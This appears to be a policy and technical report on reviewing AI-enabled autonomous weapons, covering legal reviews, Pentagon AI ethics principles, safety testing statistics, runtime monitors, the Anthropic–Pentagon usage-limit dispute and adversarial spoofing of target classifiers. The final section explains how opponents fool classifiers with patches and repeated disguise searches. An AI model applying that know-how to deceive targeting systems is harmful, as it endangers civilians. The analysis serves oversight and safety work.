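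These triggers work only if someone notices the change. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects for an October 2026 report. Officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and includes tools that aren't weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. But if nobody collects data from the field, a lawyer is unlikely to learn that a classifier has started to fail in a new place.

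### Whether one legal review is enough

The Congressional Research Service's questions for Congress include whether current review processes and legal standards for autonomous weapons are adequate. Lawyers disagree on the answer, but few want to abandon the present system.

The case for keeping the current legal review is that its three questions don't depend on technology. They worked for armour-piercing bullets and blinding lasers, and a reviewer can ask them about a classifier. If retraining changes what the weapon does, the rules on modifications already provide for another review. Commanders, helped by legal advisers, must also follow the law of war in every attack, so the weapons review doesn't have to anticipate every battlefield. McKee and Colclough accept much of this, writing that the system has served the force "exceedingly well" and goes well beyond what the law requires.

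They complain about the speed of review, because troops may need to update a classifier within hours, while a single Army headquarters office reviews substantial changes. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, also start from the observation that battlefield technology is outpacing militaries, and they want to optimise weapons reviews for that pace. One official response is the ten-day target for counter-drone legal reviews, but the ten days begin only when the lawyers have the information they need, so the target doesn't help with slow testing.

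Other lawyers doubt that the traditional method is enough, however quickly reviewers apply it. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) calls legal reviews essential but insufficient, partly because features of military AI limit what a method developed for traditional weapons can do. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues for building legal requirements into a system throughout its life, in addition to the Article 36 review. It focuses especially on software that supports targeting decisions, which a review limited to weapons can easily miss.

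*Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses cyber weapons as a guide to when a learning system should trigger another review. The comparison is useful because developers keep changing cyber weapons too. The hardest case would be a weapon that goes on learning after deployment. After a single day's use, its parameters could differ from those the lawyer reviewed, without anyone having decided to modify it. If a weapon's classifier changes only when developers retrain it, the lawyer has a definite new version to review.

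The critics have the better argument about learned functions, because the facts behind a legal opinion can change even when the weapon's appearance and purpose do not. But a full review after every retraining would be impractical if an enemy changed its camouflage each week. Reviewers would either delay urgent updates or start approving them without much thought.

As a possible compromise, McKee and Colclough suggest that headquarters lawyers review the basic system and lawyers in the theatre of operations review modifications to it. They also want the Army to define more strictly when retraining requires a new review. Headquarters lawyers could set that limit in their first opinion. For example, the opinion could cover any retrained version that mistakes no more than 1 percent of civilian trucks for military ones in a specified set of tests. Headquarters would then review any version that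 exceeded the limit and any plan to use the weapon in terrain that the tests left out.

Under this plan, testers would have to be as close to the troops as the lawyers are. A brigade's lawyer can read a test result quickly but can't measure a classifier's error rate. If the Army delegated the legal decision without providing test equipment, suitable pictures and people who know how to use them, it would get faster opinions based on less evidence. Testers would also have to add new objects as troops found them, because the old pictures wouldn't show whether a classifier retrained on tanks with tyres now mistakes heaps of animal feed for tanks.

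Outsiders can't easily tell how the services handle any of this, because the legal opinions are confidential. Opinio Juris accepts that states have legitimate reasons for secrecy but suggests that they could still disclose how they conduct reviews, when in a weapon's life they do so, and which standards they apply. The Pentagon's 2017 answers gave some of this information, but several of the regulations they describe are out of date. Updated answers could explain whether retraining counts as a modification without revealing anything about a particular weapon.

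## AI ethical principles inside the weapon review

Besides the legal review, a US weapon that uses AI has to meet five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted for all its AI, not only for weapons. Mark Esper, then defense secretary, approved them in a memorandum of 21 February 2020. In June 2022 the department followed with its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which the Department of the Air Force describes as an outline of how the department will integrate AI responsibly. The 2023 directive then copied the five principles into its statement of policy:

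- Responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology well enough, and they can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- Reliable: the AI has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
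- Governable: the AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it is possible to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The AI ethical principles also apply to AI in semi-autonomous weapons, including munitions that don't need senior review. They still apply when the senior review is waived, but senior officials then don't check whether the weapon meets them.

### Who has to write the requirements

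Nobody can test a weapon against wording this general, so the Department of Defense gave several offices the job of making it specific.

| Office | Duty under the directive |
|---|---|
| Under secretary for research and engineering | Work with the chief digital and AI officer on "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles and the 2022 strategy; oversee similar requirements for all the non-AI parts of a weapon |
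| Chief digital and AI officer | Work with the under secretary on the same requirements; set policy on how programs define them and make them testable; issue guidance on testing AI in weapons |
| Director of operational test and evaluation | Set standards for collecting data after fielding |
| Military services and other buyers | Design weapons with robust AI, in line with the 2022 strategy |
| Combatant commanders | Use AI in weapons consistently with the principles and the strategy |

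One office oversees the requirements for the non-AI parts, but two offices "collaborate" on the requirements for the AI ethical principles, so it is unclear who is responsible if that work doesn't get done. The directive sets no deadline for the requirements and doesn't order anyone to publish them.

The senior review checks the principles only lightly. The first approval requires only plans, and the second requires only that use of the AI "will be consistent" with the principles. The second requirement is a prediction, so a weapon could arguably pass without a measured result for any of the five principles.

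### A requirement, a test and a pass mark

In November 2023 the Chief Digital and AI Office released a toolkit to help programs apply the principles. A team using it turns a list of concerns into specific requirements, then gathers evidence, keeps a written log and monitors the system in the field. The next table applies roughly that order to two principles, using the example of a loitering munition whose image classifier picks the target. Its numbers are illustrative, because the principles contain none.

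| | Traceable | Governable |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | The classifier mistakes harvesters for tanks, and nobody can find out why | The munition dives at a harvester, and nobody can stop it or its successors |
| Requirement | Each version has a number linked to its training images, labels and settings, and each image has a recorded source, place and terrain | The munition breaks off on command or when it meets an unfamiliar object, and the service can disable a faulty version everywhere within 24 hours |
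| Test | Outside auditors pick 300 training images at random and look for their records | Testers send abort commands during flights with inert warheads, show the classifier objects that its training left out, and hold a recall drill |
| Pass mark | All 300 images have complete records | Every timely abort works; the munition breaks off from at least 99 percent of the unfamiliar objects but no more than 5 percent of real targets; no recalled version can launch after 24 hours |

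The sample size is 300 because, if 1 percent of the training images had no record, a random sample of that size would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all. Finding a record for every sampled image is therefore decent evidence that fewer than 1 percent of the training images lack one.

The principle requires people to understand the technology as well as keep good records. To test this, testers could show trained operators 100 scenes and ask them to predict whether the classifier will get each one right. The classifier should fail in about half the scenes. If it were right in 95 of them, an operator who always predicted success would score 95 percent without understanding the classifier.

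Applying the governable principle requires a definition of "timely". Suppose the munition dives 300 metres at 50 metres a second, which takes six seconds, and needs the last 100 metres to pull out. An abort command must arrive within the first four seconds. If the radio link takes half a second, the operator has three and a half seconds to notice the mistake and react. If trained operators usually need five seconds, the design fails even though the abort button works.

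The test limits how often a munition may abandon real targets, because one that broke off every dive would pass everything else but be useless.

The governable principle doesn't specify who or what must disengage the weapon. A missile that nobody can call back could meet the principle by breaking off an attack on its own. On a looser reading, the service could meet it by withdrawing the remaining missiles after the first bad attack, though this wouldn't prevent the deaths from that attack.

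### Whether the principles add anything

Much of what the AI ethical principles require is already in other rules. The responsible principle restates the directive's requirement for human judgment and care, and the reliable principle mostly restates the directive's testing rules. The directive also requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, and an engineer following MIL-STD-882E would probably consider an abort command even without the principles.

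Traceability adds more, because MIL-STD-882E's rules for software analysis don't mention training data. An audit of the training images could reveal before any launch that none shows farmland. Traceability wouldn't show that the classifier works, since a program can keep complete records of a poor set of images.

The equitable principle could make a weapon program report a classifier's errors separately for each kind of vehicle and each region. It may be the easiest principle to underrate, because it sounds out of place in a weapon review. If 90 percent of the civilian trucks in a test were lorries and the rest were pickups, a classifier that mistook 0.5 percent of the lorries and 5.5 percent of the pickups for military trucks would have an average error rate of 1 percent. In a region where nearly all civilians drive pickups, the rate would be more than 5 percent. A hazard record that gave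 only the average would not show the difference.

For the most part, good testers do this already, and a program with bad testers will satisfy the principles, as written, with paperwork. Their practical value depends on whether the two offices turn them into requirements that a program can fail.

It is unclear whether the principles have ever stopped a program. Officials don't disclose the results of senior reviews, and a military service could drop a project over the principles before that stage without announcing it.

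### What the 2026 documents changed

The Department of War (2026) redefined "responsible AI" in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth signed on 9 January. The relevant paragraph, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", rules out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that makes their answers less truthful, and models whose suppliers' usage policies may limit lawful military applications. The strategy gave the chief digital and AI officer 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

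The strategy neither names the five principles nor rescinds them. It orders the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy's instructions, which could change the 2022 strategy and the toolkit. Defense One (2026) counts responsible AI and ethical considerations among the "blockers" that the strategy is meant to eliminate. The strategy's own list of blockers mentions neither, but it includes testing and certification, along with other policies that slow fielding.

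The new objectivity benchmarks barely apply to a target classifier, because they concern a model's answers to users' prompts. Adding pictures of pickup trucks to the training data so that the weapon attacks fewer of them by mistake is not ideological tuning.

The larger change is in the responsible offices' duties. The chief digital and AI officer must now measure how fast projects deploy AI and must get the latest commercial models to troops within 30 days of public release. The under secretary for research and engineering must run a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The same two offices must write testable requirements for the principles. Under the directive, only the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but it is unclear whether the board could waive a requirement based on the principles, which aren't statutory. The strategy also tells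 the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which an official could cite against a lengthy audit of training data.

The White House memorandum that ordered the directive's revision in June lists its own requirements for AI. "Steerable" and "controllable" are close to the governable principle, but nothing on the list corresponds to equitable or traceable. The memorandum's definition of robustness is stricter than the reliable principle because it extends beyond the intended operating conditions, while the principle limits testing to defined uses.

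The principles remain part of the weapon review for now because the 2023 directive reprints them in full. If a revised directive leaves them out, the 2020 memorandum might still apply to the department's AI in general, but the senior officials would no longer have to check weapons against it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The "any lawful use" clause was already central to the dispute with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department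 asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also made a moral argument, since it considered the limits essential to its founding purpose.

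The department argued that the military and its elected commander-in-chief make military decisions, and that a supplier must not be able to veto those decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. He also said the company had told the department to call for permission in real time if it wanted an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues more generally that troops face operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical AI system reserves control over its lawful uses.

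On 24 February Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to accept all lawful uses. The company refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which led to two court cases.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
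| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: the designation was unlawful, and the government had retaliated against protected speech | 25 September 2026: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Practical effect | A permanent injunction against the broader designation and related agency actions | The department may remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

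The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The D.C. Circuit majority thought the risk could arise before the department receives a model. It held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" the product's design, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

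The two courts also viewed the evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's claim that a potential operation would breach its terms. The California judge discussed what appears to be the same refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. She also found no evidence that Anthropic had acted to stop a military operation. The dissenting judge in Washington thought the second statute, like the first, requires malicious intent.

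Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* points out that the appeals court distinguished the California reasoning rather than rejecting it, so both results can stand. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing in its reply of 18 November, the latest known step in the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed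 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Why a supplier's limit is not a government review

A usage limit is a contract term that covers one company's product. Anthropic's limit could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but the department could still build them by buying from another vendor. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its limit and couldn't see how the department used Claude.

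The senior review applies no matter which company supplies the AI. Officials examine a particular weapon, including its mission, targets and environment, and can approve it. Anthropic's limit ruled out a whole kind of use, regardless of the weapon. It may also have covered systems that the directive exempts or leaves out, such as command software, depending on how the contract defined autonomous warfare.

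A supplier's acceptance of an "any lawful use" clause doesn't exempt a weapon from the senior review. But the directive is department policy and requires more than the law does. Fielding an autonomous weapon without the three signatures would violate that policy, yet it could still be a lawful use under the contract. A supplier that accepted the clause because it trusted the senior review would be relying on rules that the department can change without changing the contract.

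The department has the better argument about who should decide, because its officials answer to the president and Congress for the use of force, while a company answers mainly to its owners. The company's technical warning may still be right, since a supplier may know about failures that the department's testers haven't found. A munition that breaks off an attack when it is unsure of its target could meet the governable principle if the government specified that behaviour. If the supplier trained the behaviour in without the government's agreement, the appeals court's reading suggests that it could count as a supply-chain risk.

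The directive doesn't require the senior officials reviewing a weapon to ask what the supplier thinks its model can't do. A program office could use the contract to require a written list of the model's known failures from the supplier, and then give that list to the officials. The supplier would still have no say in whether they approve the weapon.

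## What software rigor and testing can show about a learned function

Under MIL-STD-882E, a munition whose classifier selects the target has a software criticality index of 1, the strictest level. Its developers must therefore analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, then do in-depth safety testing. These tasks suit software that people write line by line, and some work much better than others on a trained neural network.

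Navy engineers Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), with funding from the Navy's ordnance safety office, concluded in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that doing all the required work on a learned function would "likely be impossible" if the function could lead to a catastrophic mishap. Their main difficulty was the code analysis, but the problems begin earlier, with the requirements.

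### Requirements

A requirement for hand-written software can state the correct output for every input. For example, a fuze might have to stay unarmed until the munition has flown 200 metres. A reviewer can ask what the fuze does at 199 metres, at 201 metres, and when the distance reading is missing.

"Recognise a tank" is not a complete requirement in this sense. It doesn't specify whether a burnt-out wreck counts, or a captured tank that friendly troops now drive, or a monument in a village square. It leaves out the distance, the light and how much of the tank the camera can see, as well as everything that isn't a tank, including all civilian vehicles. Developers train a classifier because nobody can list the right answer for every possible picture.

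NAVAIR (2021), the Navy's aviation command, told safety engineers that expectations for an AI system need to define how likely it is to succeed. A better requirement for a tank classifier might cover daylight, desert and farmland, distances under 300 metres, and vehicles that are at least half visible. Under those conditions, the classifier would have to recognise 90 percent of the listed tank models and mistake no more than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. Testers can check that, but someone still has to decide which civilian vehicles to include and may overlook some, such as combine harvesters.

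The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad, too narrow, incomplete, subjective or untestable.

The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities also expect developers to trace each safety requirement to the hazard it addresses, the design and the finished software. An engineer can trace "Don't dive outside the permitted area" to a few lines of code that compare two positions, but can't trace "Don't attack harvesters" to any particular line. The engineer can at best list the training pictures that show harvesters and the results of tests on other harvesters. This list is still useful because, if it is empty, the engineer can spot the gap before any flight.

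### Architecture and design

Architecture analysis examines how a system's parts connect. Most of it works as well for a munition with a neural network as for any other, because it does not depend on what the network has learned. A reviewer can check whether the classifier's label alone can start a dive, whether the munition confirms its position first, what it does if the classifier crashes, and whether an interlock has its own sensor and power supply.

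Nagy and Sivapragasam studied a fictional system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one person. The robots follow GPS waypoints for most of the route. At a set distance from the recipient, a separate switching function hands control to a neural network, which recognises the recipient from colour and infrared images. Delivery to the wrong person would be a catastrophic mishap. Ordinary analysis can cover the waypoint-following and the switching function, but it can't show whether the network will identify the right person.

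Design analysis can find some faults in the recognition system too. For example, a reviewer can calculate that if a munition's camera is 640 pixels wide and has a 40-degree field of view, each pixel covers about 1.1 metres at a distance of one kilometre. A seven-metre tank is then about six pixels long, so no amount of training is likely to make the classifier reliable at that distance.

But approving a design doesn't settle how the trained model will behave. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells testers to allow for the randomness of training, which can produce different models from the same data. Developers may also compress a model to fit the munition's small computer, and the manual requires testers to consider how compression affects it. Testers therefore need to test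 the version that will be installed in the munition.

### Code

Code analysis is good at finding ordinary bugs in the program that runs a classifier. For instance, a list of labels in the wrong order could make the munition treat every truck as a tank. The analysis also covers the code for the interlock, the permitted area, and the storage and transfer of images.

Nagy and Sivapragasam cite modified condition/decision coverage for the strictest index. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a munition dives only when it is armed, it is inside its area and its confidence that the target is a tank exceeds 90 percent, four tests are enough. In one test all three conditions are true, and in each of the other three a different single condition is false.

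Code coverage shows very little about a neural network, because the network's code mostly multiplies and adds in the same order for every picture. Processing a single picture can run nearly every line, so testers could reach almost full coverage without learning how the network classifies another picture.

Two munitions could run identical code with different parameters (weights), and only one might attack harvesters. But reading the weights doesn't help much either. If a classifier's raw score for "tank" were t + 3s, where t measured how much the object seemed to have tracks and s measured how sandy the ground was, a reviewer would notice that sand counted three times as much as tracks. A real network can have millions of weights, and most apply to intermediate quantities that have no name. Some tools highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the score, which can expose a reliance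 on sand, but only in pictures that someone thought to try.

A program can read the standard in two ways. It can count a review of the surrounding code and the network's arithmetic as the required code analysis. Or it can agree with Nagy and Sivapragasam that the analysis is incomplete, in which case the default risk is high and a top acquisition executive has to accept it. The second reading is less convenient but more honest, because the analysis is meant to find out what the software might do. In the engineers' table of stakeholders, the program manager is "pressured to meet military requirement" and accepts the risk, while the user assumes the system is safe.

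The Pentagon has started to develop separate rules for machine learning. *Workforce Development* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes an online course for safety engineers that draws on level-of-rigor guidance for machine learning and includes a lesson on a separate machine learning criticality index. That approach could replace code coverage with work on data and training. For now, it supplements the standard's tables without changing them.

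### Code that AI writes

AI can also write the ordinary code around a classifier. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". The code must go through much the same review and security testing as human-written code, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Developers remain accountable for the result, which Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes to mean that they could be in trouble if something goes wrong.

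Human review can work well for AI-generated code because an engineer can read it. In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, the software modernisation lead at a Navy weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, says developers there reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. An engineer can't review a file of weights in the same way.

A separate rule in the instruction is more relevant to a classifier. For each AI-enabled capability, the department's organisations must assess the risks of the particular use, define measurable performance benchmarks, verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory, and keep monitoring the benchmarks during operation. The instruction sets no pass marks. It also doesn't apply to software funded by research and prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use,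 so developers may have trained several versions of a classifier before the rule applies.

### What a clean test record proves

Testing is the only required task that directly examines what a network has learned. Testers cannot try every input, because even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has more than 10^24,000 possible versions. They have to use a sample, and there are statistical limits to what a sample can prove.

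If a classifier fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were any higher, the test would have had more than a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure. The table compares this bound with the standard's example probability ranges.

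| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Best risk level this supports for a catastrophic hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | High |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Serious |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | Medium |

A program manager can accept a catastrophic hazard without higher approval only if its risk level is medium. Showing that by this method would take about three million launches without a failure, or 57 years at one launch every ten minutes, day and night. Programs will therefore rely mostly on stored pictures and simulations, which are much cheaper but may not match what the munition encounters in use.

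With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, so testers need roughly 470 trials instead of 300 to support a claim of 1 percent. Developers may prefer to retrain the classifier and start again, but the new version needs its own 300 trials without a failure, and repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If developers produce ten versions that each fail 1 percent of the time, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one passes a fresh test of 300 trials. Anyone judging a clean result therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

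The trials also have to be independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second takes 300 pictures of the same truck in ten seconds, but those pictures are much closer to one trial than to 300.

Tests also have to measure the right thing. A 1 percent bound on the chance of misidentifying each civilian vehicle can allow a much higher chance of error over a whole flight. If a munition examines 20 civilian vehicles on one flight and has an independent 1 percent chance of misidentifying each, it has about an 18 percent chance of misidentifying at least one.

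The hardest requirement to meet is that the trials represent the conditions of use. Suppose a classifier never fails in the desert but fails on 1 percent of flights over farmland. Three million desert trials would produce no failures. If a tenth of its real flights were over farmland, its overall failure rate would be one in 1,000, a thousand times the limit the desert trials seemed to establish. Testing each combination of conditions separately avoids this problem but requires many trials. Six kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three times of day make 72 combinations, and 300 trials of each would total 21,600.

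The 2024 manual addresses several of these problems. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that they don't share with the developers, and it must include unfamiliar examples as well as ones like the training data. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the real operating environment. These are good rules, but testers can't collect data from battlefield conditions that no one has predicted.

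The manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, because the methods for testing them aren't mature. It also describes system safety as avoiding unnecessary harm to "users, equipment, or other systems", which leaves out civilian bystanders. Testers should still catch some attacks on civilians because, under the manual, they also measure how often a system performs unintended tasks.

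### The directive's testing and monitoring rules

The robustness test for AI in DoD Directive 3000.09 is based on the design requirements, so it adds little if the only requirement is "recognise a tank". The directive's testing rules apply whether or not senior Pentagon test officials oversee the weapon.

The rules require programs to use automated tools such as simulation, wherever feasible, to check that a software update hasn't degraded critical safety features. A change in how the weapon moves between operating states, such as searching and diving, may require testing the whole system again. For example, an update might let a munition abandon a dive and return to searching, so it could encounter new objects after an operator thought the attack was over.

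The military service that owns a weapon must also monitor whether changes to its design or environment call for more testing. This is probably the most useful way the directive addresses the limits of testing, because each mission is a trial under real conditions. But a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so the service needs a final picture or another sensor to find out what it hit. If the service knows of no mistakes in 1,000 attacks but has checked only a random sample of 300, all of them correct, the upper bound on the rate of mistaken attacks is still 1 percent.

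Under the 2024 manual, test organisations must enable timely detection of data drift, a gradual change in the pictures or other inputs that a system receives. They must also support ways to switch a fielded system off or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. Program managers need a plan that states in advance what will trigger new testing, which could prevent some arguments about retrained classifiers.

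### The operational test office

Much of this depends on the director of operational test and evaluation, whose office sets testing standards, approves test plans for major programs and judges whether the weapons it oversees meet the standards. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that some of its work was redundant and not required by law. The Pentagon has since also requested a two-thirds cut to the office's budget.

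The services' own test agencies plan and run most operational tests, so testing continues even with a smaller central office. But fewer people outside the services can now object if all the test pictures came from the desert. Under the directive, data collection after initial testing and extra tests for new operating states also happen "as directed by" this office. If its staff are too busy to direct this work, a weapon could get less testing without anyone breaking a rule.

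### Limits that work during flight

Supporters of autonomous weapons can fairly reply that nobody has to prove a classifier safe by itself. Other parts of the weapon can limit the harm from the classifier's mistakes, and restricting the weapon's missions can make those mistakes less likely. Nagy and Sivapragasam argue that, without new methods of analysis, the most effective approach is to make safety depend less on the AI. For a catastrophic hazard, they recommend aiming for category 3, with redundant safeguards. They acknowledge that this is difficult because the AI may be the only part of a system that reviews the data and decides what to do.

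The 2025 guidebook recommends several methods, including runtime assurance, in which a simpler program monitors a complex function and overrides it when it breaks a limit, and code isolation, which separates critical software from the rest. Engineers can then set out the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument for why the whole system is safe enough. But the guidebook is advisory, and it excludes decision aids that don't physically act, such as software that only recommends targets to a person.

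Older safety guidance takes a similar approach. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) supplements MIL-STD-882E with 36 precepts: nine for managing programs, 12 for operating uncrewed systems and 15 for designing them. It also discusses fixed checkpoints and ways to bound autonomous functions. Programs should explain any departure from the precepts, and the official who accepts the risk should approve any risk the departure adds. The guide defines a "control entity" as a person or software with authority to control the system. Under that definition, monitoring software could be the control entity that stops a mistake. The standard leaves unclear whether it could.

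Combining safeguards can greatly reduce the number of trials. Suppose a munition may fly only over a closed military area, and a separate heat sensor can cancel its attacks. Testers might collect this evidence:

- In 3,000 independent checks of the area, they find no civilian vehicle, so at most about one flight in 1,000 should meet one.
- The classifier correctly rejects 300 out of 300 civilian vehicles, so it should mistake at most about 1 percent for targets.
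- The heat sensor cancels the attack for 300 out of 300 objects that fooled the classifier, so it should miss at most about 1 percent of such objects.

If no flight meets more than one civilian vehicle, the bound on mistaken attacks is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10 million per flight. Proving the same figure directly would take about 30 million launches without a mistaken attack. The combined claim is slightly less certain than a direct test would be. Each of the three bounds has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15 percent.

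The third test is difficult to carry out. If the classifier mistakes 1 percent of civilian vehicles for targets, testers would need about 30,000 vehicles to find 300 that it misidentifies. They could deliberately look for objects that are hard to classify, but those might not be typical of the ones the munition will encounter. The calculation also assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the sensors.

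A monitor can enforce only limits that engineers can write down. It can check position, time, speed and heat, but engineers use a classifier because they can't write a reliable rule for telling military trucks from civilian ones. Within the permitted area, the choice of target still depends on what the network learned.

Mission restrictions work best when the weapon enforces them through a technical safeguard, such as one that prevents a munition from diving outside stored coordinates. Telling commanders in the manual to avoid farmland is a procedure, the kind of safeguard that MIL-STD-882E ranks last.

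The argument is therefore strong for a weapon that defends a ship or patrols an empty test range, and much weaker for one that hunts trucks near villages. If every flight over farmland meets a civilian vehicle, the first safeguard in the example no longer applies, and the bound rises from one in 10 million to one in 10,000. The risk is serious again, even though the classifier and the heat sensor work as before.

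## Spoofing and perception failure in machine-learning targeting

Test results predict a classifier's mistakes only if the weapon is later used in the kinds of scene it was tested on. In war, conditions change on their own, and an opponent can also change them deliberately. A munition may attack the wrong object because its classifier made a mistake in a familiar kind of scene, because conditions differed from those in its training, or because an opponent used deception. The result can look the same in each case, but each possibility requires different evidence before the weapon is fielded.

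### Ordinary mistakes and changed conditions

Ordinary misclassification happens because different objects can produce nearly the same picture. At long range or behind a tree, a military truck and a civilian one may differ by only a few pixels. Designers can reduce mistaken attacks by raising the confidence threshold the munition must reach before it dives, but it will then miss more real targets. For example, at a threshold of 90 percent, a munition might recognise 95 percent of military trucks and mistake 1 percent of civilian ones for targets. Raising the threshold to 99 percent might cut the mistakes to 0.2 percent but leave the munition recognising only 80 percent of military trucks. Testers can measure this trade-off, and the program can use the results to choose a threshold.

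Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. On a cool night, an infrared camera shows a recently driven truck as a warm shape on cold ground. On a summer afternoon, the ground and the roofs of parked cars may be just as warm. A classifier trained only on night images may have learned to rely on a contrast that is absent in the afternoon or that marks the wrong vehicles.

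The classifier's confidence can stay high when this happens. In 2021 the US Air Force described a target recogniser that was confident and mostly wrong. Raising the confidence threshold does little in such a case, because many of the wrong answers will still pass.

*SABER*, a program page from the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), describes a significant amount of research on keeping AI accurate through natural changes in its data. The 2023 directive also added requirements to test robustness and monitor data inputs. These measures suit changes that a military service can foresee or observe. If a classifier fails in summer, the service can collect summer images and retrain it, and the weather won't change to exploit another weakness, as an adversary might.

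### Why deception is different

Camouflage and dummy tanks are much older than AI, but a classifier adds a new weakness. It may rely on features that a person would never use, so an alteration that a human observer would ignore can change its output. According to DARPA, researchers had shown by 2014 that they could manipulate AI if they controlled its input. Later work covered corrupted training data, theft of the model, and printed patches that help an object evade recognition.

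Some deceptions hide a real target, which wastes a munition. Others could make a civilian vehicle look like a target, the danger Senator Gallego raised in his letter to Hegseth.

A classifier's average error rate is a poor guide to how it will perform against an opponent, who can search for the rare cases in which it fails. Suppose an opponent has a copy of the classifier and tries 1,000 disguises on it, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. The opponent can then reuse any disguise that worked, so the weapon can fail much more often than its average error rate suggests.

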